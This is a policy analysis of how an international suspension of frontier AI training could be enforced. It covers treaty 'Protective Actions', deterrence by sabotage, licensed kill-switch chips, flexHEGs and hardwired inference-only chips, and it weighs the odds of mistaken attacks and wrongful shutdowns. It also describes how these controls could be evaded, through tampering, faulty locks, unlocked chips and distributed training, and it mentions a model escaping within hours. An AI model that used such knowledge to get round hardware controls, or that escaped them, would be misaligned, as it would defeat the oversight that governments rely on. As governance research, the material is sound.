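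The new team has therefore continued to produce detailed evidence, and no member of the Security Council can veto its reports. It has less standing than the panel because it has no UN mandate and consists of the United States and close partners. This makes its findings easier for Russia and China to dismiss, although Russia had also disputed the panel's. Neither body could stop a shipment. The sanctions resolutions provide for inspecting suspicious ships, but a government has to be willing to inspect them, and Russia was itself buying the goods.

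An AI treaty could prepare for the same problem by letting willing members keep inspectors working if the common body deadlocked. Countries could still refuse the inspectors entry, but the inspectors could collect satellite images, trade records and testimony from people who had worked on a forbidden project.

### Protective Actions

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has an article on "Protective Actions" that allows member states to use their own armed forces and hackers to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, but the treaty does not create an international army. Scher and colleagues base this permission on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

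Any member may act alone, without a vote, if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is violating the agreement in order to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. Members should first try milder steps, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, but they may skip these in an emergency or when time is short. They may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or disable or destroy its facilities.

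The draft requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must try to spare civilians. At the start, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. It may not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards and may call for sanctions if the attack was unjustified.

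This review would be weak in the cases that matter most, because the Council decides by consensus and the United States or China could block a finding against itself. An earlier version of the treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would provide a stronger check because its 15-member Council decides most matters by majority. But that version also lowers the burden of proof by having members assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence.

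The legal basis is doubtful too. Article 51 of the UN Charter protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but that exception is hard to apply to a model that might become dangerous in a year. Treaty members could agree among themselves to tolerate such strikes, but their agreement would not bind a state outside the treaty.

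Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in December 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that governments will use force against weapons programmes, but not that force stops the programmes for good. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years, and the 2025 strikes also disrupted inspections in Iran. An attack on a data centre could similarly lead a government to expel inspectors and hide its remaining chips.

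### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage its project, and no state would make the attempt because each would expect this response.

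Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. They could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes the relationship between the great powers. To make it safer, they suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to prevent attacks based on a misunderstanding.

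One advantage of the proposal over collective enforcement is that it does not rely on uninterested states to punish a violator. The United States and China would each be protecting themselves, so neither would want to leave the job to the other. The proposal would also work if states disagreed about what went wrong, as League of Nations members and the parties to the Iran deal often did.

Deterrence through threats of sabotage would not amount to a suspension. Two rivals could both keep improving their models up to whatever point each thought the other would tolerate, and neither has announced its limit. Gradual improvement in AI research inside a company is also harder to detect than a missile launch, which is visible within minutes. If sabotage is covert, engineers may blame a failed training run on a software bug, and their government may not realise that anyone is threatening it. Open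 sabotage makes the threat clearer but is more likely to provoke retaliation.

Protective Actions at least start from written limits, such as a maximum size for training runs, so a state can know in advance what might get it attacked. Under deterrence by sabotage, a state might be attacked for a project its own experts considered safe, only because its rival feared being dominated.

### Nuclear-armed violators and escalation

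The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and both have nuclear weapons. Force is therefore most dangerous against the states where a forbidden project is most likely to succeed. Under the draft treaty, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as provocative or retaliate against it. It is hard to imagine the United States keeping that promise after Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas, or China keeping it after an American strike near Beijing.

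Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would accept limited military action, and that stating the threat openly makes it more credible. Their argument depends heavily on their estimate of the danger. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. A strike would delay the project and halve that chance, but would carry a 6 per cent risk of starting a nuclear war. It would remove 5 percentage points of risk and add 6, making matters worse. If the government instead put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, the strike would remove 10 points and add 6, reducing the overall risk.

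The rival has to guess which estimate the government believes. If it guesses 10 per cent, it may ignore a threat that the government intends to carry out. Cyberattacks are less likely than missiles to start a war, but they are less certain to work. Bombing can stop a training run by destroying chips that would take years to replace, but it cannot recall a finished model whose weights are already in other countries.

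Force is more practical against a company or criminal group in a country whose government cooperates, or against a weaker state. Smaller states would therefore be accepting a rule that others could enforce on them but not on the two main developers.

### Mistaken attacks

From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one serving ordinary customers. Satellites can show its size and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not what its chips are computing. The United States and Britain had more evidence than that when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

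Letting any member act alone makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose ten states examine ambiguous evidence about a harmless project, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is about 40 per cent. If six of the ten had to agree, the chance of a mistaken attack would be less than 1 in 100,000. The vote would rarely block action against a project that really was dangerous. If each state had an 80 per cent chance of recognising the danger, at least six would do so about 97 per cent of the time.

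The benefit would be smaller in practice, because allies share intelligence and tend to make the same mistakes. Voting also takes time, and friends of the violator may vote no for reasons unrelated to the evidence. But the comparison shows why force should have different rules from other enforcement. Sanctions usually fail because too few states act, so it makes sense to encourage each state to join. With military force, one state acting on bad information can cause a disaster. A treaty could let a single member start an inspection but require a majority for an attack.

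### A force that no one can check

A standing force under common command would reduce the need for attacks by individual states, but someone would have to control it. American Foreign Relations, an online reference work, argues that if the United Nations had an army it could use without asking its members, it would already be a world government. That is a fair description of a force able to defeat the American or Chinese army, which no government is offering to create, but an exaggeration for a few hundred engineers who can seal a machine room only when local police let them in.

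In 1944, before the UN existed, the legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued that an international organisation's armed forces should act only to carry out a court's decision, never on the orders of a political body. White (2020), in *From Covenant to Charter*, finds this attractive in principle but thinks it overlooks the political power that both the League and the UN were built around. The Charter let the great powers decide for themselves when to use force, as they had wanted.

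An AI force that seized chips and model weights from violators might eventually hold enough of both to build the most powerful AI system in the world, a problem Kelsen did not have to consider. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring the force to seal or destroy what it took, and by keeping the weights in storage that no single government could open. It could also require that different people investigate violations, order shutdowns and carry them out. Disabling the chips remotely would avoid sending anyone into the building, but the treaty would still have to specify who may give the order.

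Kelsen's court would be too slow for a model that could escape within hours. One compromise would be to let inspectors seal a site for two weeks on their own authority, and require a court's approval for anything longer or more destructive. A company in a cooperative country would probably have to obey. A nuclear-armed government could still refuse to let the inspectors in, and no court could force it to admit them.

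## Enforcement built into AI chips

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that need regular permission from outside the country to keep working. A government that refused to admit inspectors could not keep data centres with such chips running for long without that permission. Whoever issues the permission could start a suspension just by no longer issuing it, and the suspension could take effect automatically and fairly quickly, without a police force.

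### A licence that runs out

The permission would be a digital licence, a short message that the issuer signs with a secret code called a private key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. Each licence adds to the amount of computation the chip may do, and the chip stops when it has used up that amount. The Iran snapback had a similar default, since sanctions returned unless the Security Council acted.

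*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a detailed design by James Petrie that would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs to work. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. In a milder scheme, a chip with an expired licence would keep running at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

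The length of the licence determines how fast a suspension takes effect. If licences last 30 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, the average chip will run for another 15 days after the issuer stops renewing licences. One-day licences would stop every chip within a day, but a day-long breakdown of the licensing system would also stop every chip. If each licence allows a set amount of computation instead of a set period of use, an owner who expects a suspension could leave some chips idle beforehand and use their allowance later. Cutting the power would still be quicker where the operator cooperates.

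Withholding a simple licence also stops all work on a chip. Unless the issuer can tell which chips are doing the forbidden work, it will shut down permitted uses too, such as a hospital's model.

### Five keyholders

If one government issued all the licences, it could switch off everyone else's chips. Shared control would avoid this by giving several states a key each. Finke describes a version in which any one state can halt AI development by withholding its key. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running, so it stops only if all of them withhold their licences.

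Suppose five states hold keys. In any year, each has a 5 per cent chance of withholding its key wrongly, because of a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel. When a violation is real, each has a 90 per cent chance of withholding it, except for states that protect the violator and always renew. If the states decide independently, the results are:

| Holders that must withhold to stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a real violation if one holder protects the violator | The same if two holders protect it |
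|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 66% | 0% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 0% | 0% |

If any one of the five states can stop the chips, a violator's allies have almost no chance of protecting it, but a wrongful shutdown happens about once every four or five years. If all five must agree, wrongful shutdowns almost disappear, but a single ally of the violator can block every justified one. Requiring two or three states to agree looks best in this example.

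In practice, keyholders would not be independent, so three allies could agree to shut down a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block rules aimed at them, which would bring back the veto the hardware was meant to avoid.

The rule also affects how much harm a stolen or lost key can do. If a licence needs all five signatures, a thief with one key can't issue a licence, but losing a key would stop every chip. If one signature is enough, a thief with one key can keep every chip running through a suspension. Ansari points out that nobody has settled what should happen when a keyholder fails to respond.

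### Verifying compliance or enforcing rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second processor, which would monitor the chip's work and produce signed records of, for example, how much computation a training run used. If someone broke into the case, the device would erase its secrets or disable the chip.

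States could use flexHEGs in two ways. The first is a verification-based agreement, in which states would use the records to prove to one another that they were complying. This would make violations easier to detect, but the chips would still run a forbidden job if their owner wanted them to. The other states would then have to decide whether to respond by imposing sanctions or abandoning the agreement.

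Under a ruleset-based agreement, the device would block forbidden work, such as a training run above a certain size for a model that had not passed safety checks. No government could change the rules alone, because the chips would accept new ones only with the signatures of all or a large share of the members. Enforcement would be automatic, at least for rules a chip can check. A chip can measure the size of a training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that malicious use often depends on what people do with the results.

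In the basic configuration, a set of rules might last three months before the chips needed an update. All the major states would have to sign any change, but a majority could extend the existing rules. Without that option, failed negotiations would lock every chip, and a state that had secretly found a way around its own locks could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. Letting a single state extend the rules would also be risky, because it could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres.

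Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, although it doesn't enforce anything by itself. If one side cheats under such an agreement, the other can resume its own work at once. Under a ruleset, the honest side's chips stay locked while it looks for a way to unlock them, and the cheater builds a lead.

They illustrate this with a model of two rival powers. In the model, winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe for both. Cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if the first to cheat has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, that threshold falls to 56 per cent. Anything that gives the cheater a longer head start, as locked chips might, makes cheating more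 attractive because it raises the chance of winning.

The ruleset would have the advantage if a few hours of unrestricted work could cause a disaster or give one side a decisive lead. It would also keep the agreement from collapsing suddenly, with both sides putting large numbers of unrestricted chips to forbidden use. But if only one member could break the lock, the ruleset would put the others at a disadvantage.

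### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas into a "Compute Pause Button". It would stop training runs above a certain size through licences, limits on the amount of computation that hardware can perform, and automatic shutdown of clusters that exceed a threshold. Chip tracking and export controls would support these measures. Expert panels would lower the threshold as training became more efficient, based on tests of what models could do with a given amount of computation.

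A limit on each chip's computation would not be enough. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, 100,000 of them could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a little over a day. Each chip would do only 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as a busy chip serving ordinary customers does in the same time. The hardware would therefore have to count the whole cluster's computation or prevent chips from forming large clusters.

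One option is to allow fast connections only within a small, fixed group of chips. Ansari rates the chip-based version of this limit as speculative. Ansari also reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, but slow connections may not remain an obstacle to training them this way. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware parts of their plan are not ready to use.

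### Chips held abroad and automatic penalties

Another way to make a promise believable is to let others hold something valuable that the promiser would lose by breaking the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the paper's more speculative ideas could also apply to a suspension, though they were not designed for one.

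The first is escrow, in which a third party holds the assets. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Money would be less suitable because a government could wait until its deposit was returned and then break the promise. Chips could stay abroad indefinitely, since the government could still use them there.

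Under a suspension, the United States and China could each keep part of their computing power in third countries. Unlike licences, this would not need new chips, which is a considerable advantage. But the host would still have to decide whether a violation had occurred and dare to act against a great power. Losing the chips might also be too small a penalty, since a state that expected powerful AI to transform its economy might accept the loss. Patell and Guest add that an aggressive state might take its chips back by force, although the host could try to destroy them first.

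The second idea, automatic degradation, would take the decision away from the host. If a system detected an American first strike, it would lock or destroy important American assets. An equivalent for AI might disable a country's data centres when monitors detected a forbidden training run. The detector would have to be extremely reliable, because even a fairly accurate test can produce many false alarms. Locking assets would at least be easier to reverse than destroying them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would currently agree to either arrangement.

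### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause of about ten years in training frontier models. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which run finished models, as when a chatbot answers a question. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, told *Nautilus* for its article "There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse" that the new chips would restrict operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also build the chips to run only approved models.

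Some inference-only chips could have a single model's weights built into the circuitry. According to an article in Mint, model-specific chips already exist but sell poorly because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally supervised facilities.

The proposal has two advantages over licensed chips. Nobody holds a key, so no state can switch off another's chips or keep them running in return for a favour. AI companies could also keep earning money from existing models, which would make the pause cheaper to sustain.

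It would be a slow way to start a suspension, though, because manufacturers would need time to produce the new chips. Until then, governments would have to find the existing chips and check that nobody was training AI systems on them. They would later have to phase those chips out. Fithian said the tools for checking were still under development.

Hardwired chips also do little about dangers from models already in use. If an approved model turned out to help criminals attack hospitals, the chips would keep running it until someone switched them off. A model built into the circuitry would be hard to correct. People could also use approved models to find better ways of training AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning models' inputs and outputs for forbidden research, but notes that this would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant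 chips.

Better training methods would gradually weaken the pause. Fithian estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. If the computation needed to reach the same ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the rate estimated earlier, matching Astra in the same time would take about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. The pause would probably slow that progress, since researchers need chips to test new methods. Even so, making the pause last a full decade would require removing nearly all the old chips or greatly restricting research.

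### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated how close 20 hardware mechanisms were to use. The ones a treaty would most need were generally the least developed.

| Mechanism | What exists | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company cuts off a customer | Companies already do this | Usable now |
| Inspectors visit a data centre | Needs no new technology | Usable now |
| Software estimates a chip's location from signal delays | The H100 already has suitable security features | Near-term |
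| Chip measures its own computation securely | The H100 has counters, but they are for finding faults | Needs research and development |
| Chip stops without a licence | Detailed designs | Needs research and development |
| Several states share the keys | No prototype | Speculative |

Some of the technology needed to build enforcement into chips is already on sale. Intel has used digital licences to unlock extra features on its processors, and Nvidia's H100 can prove to a remote computer that it is running approved software. These products protect ordinary business customers, but chips that enforce a treaty would have to withstand attacks by a government that owns them and can examine them for years.

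Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, licensed chips would have become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The law is not much more advanced. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. Neither the American export rule of November 2026 nor the kill switch bill in the US House of Representatives would give foreign governments a key.

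Researchers disagree about how much hardware enforcement an agreement needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitored buildings are enough for now, because inspectors can watch the chips there and an operator can cut the power. Finke likewise plans for a treaty without shared keys.

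### Old chips, secret chips and tampering

Locks built into new chips would not affect the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of these have no known owner. Inspectors could measure the power use and network traffic of older chips from outside, but only after finding them.

A country could also make chips without locks. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity. Building one secretly would become easier if dangerous work needed less advanced hardware. A state with its own chip industry could openly leave the agreement and start making unrestricted chips, although this would take long enough for others to notice and respond.

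Factories might also secretly produce faulty locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in a thousand finished devices. This would catch at least one compromised chip about 63 per cent of the time if a batch contained 1,000 of them, but only about 10 per cent of the time if it contained 100. A hundred chips are far too few to train a frontier model but more than enough to run one. To make deliberate flaws less useful, rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed.

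No lock is likely to be perfect. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's secure processors, and argues that treaty chips should be designed to show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors would still need to visit to check for that evidence. Barnett adds that mere suspicion of tampering could ruin trust in the monitoring. As a last resort, states could turn their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the income from existing models.

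### Giving a rival the switch

Governments may object to these chips even if the locks work. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any, and its security chief argued that kill switches would help hackers. China was objecting to a switch that might be under American control, and might accept a reciprocal arrangement. But Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because of the political leverage it would create.

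The problem is greatest for armed forces. A military that uses AI to plan operations or control drones will not want a rival to be able to stop its chips during a war by withholding a signature. An exemption for military chips would reassure it but leave a large loophole, because a government could train a forbidden model on the exempt chips. Aarne and Petrie say it would be hard for a chip to detect even whether it was controlling a drone.

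The coded locks on some nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted them to nuclear weapons stationed with its European allies, whose forces cannot use the weapons without American authorisation. The allies accepted the locks because the weapons were American and the alliance protected their countries. A state that let a rival control similar locks on chips it had paid for would be making a much larger concession.

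A switch that either side could use would also affect the United States and China unequally, because a complete shutdown would idle far more American chips than Chinese ones. Aarne and Petrie expect that a mutual veto would help the state that is behind, which could use it to make the other slow down or share its technology. The United States therefore has the most to lose from such a switch, and its companies design most of the chips that would need one.
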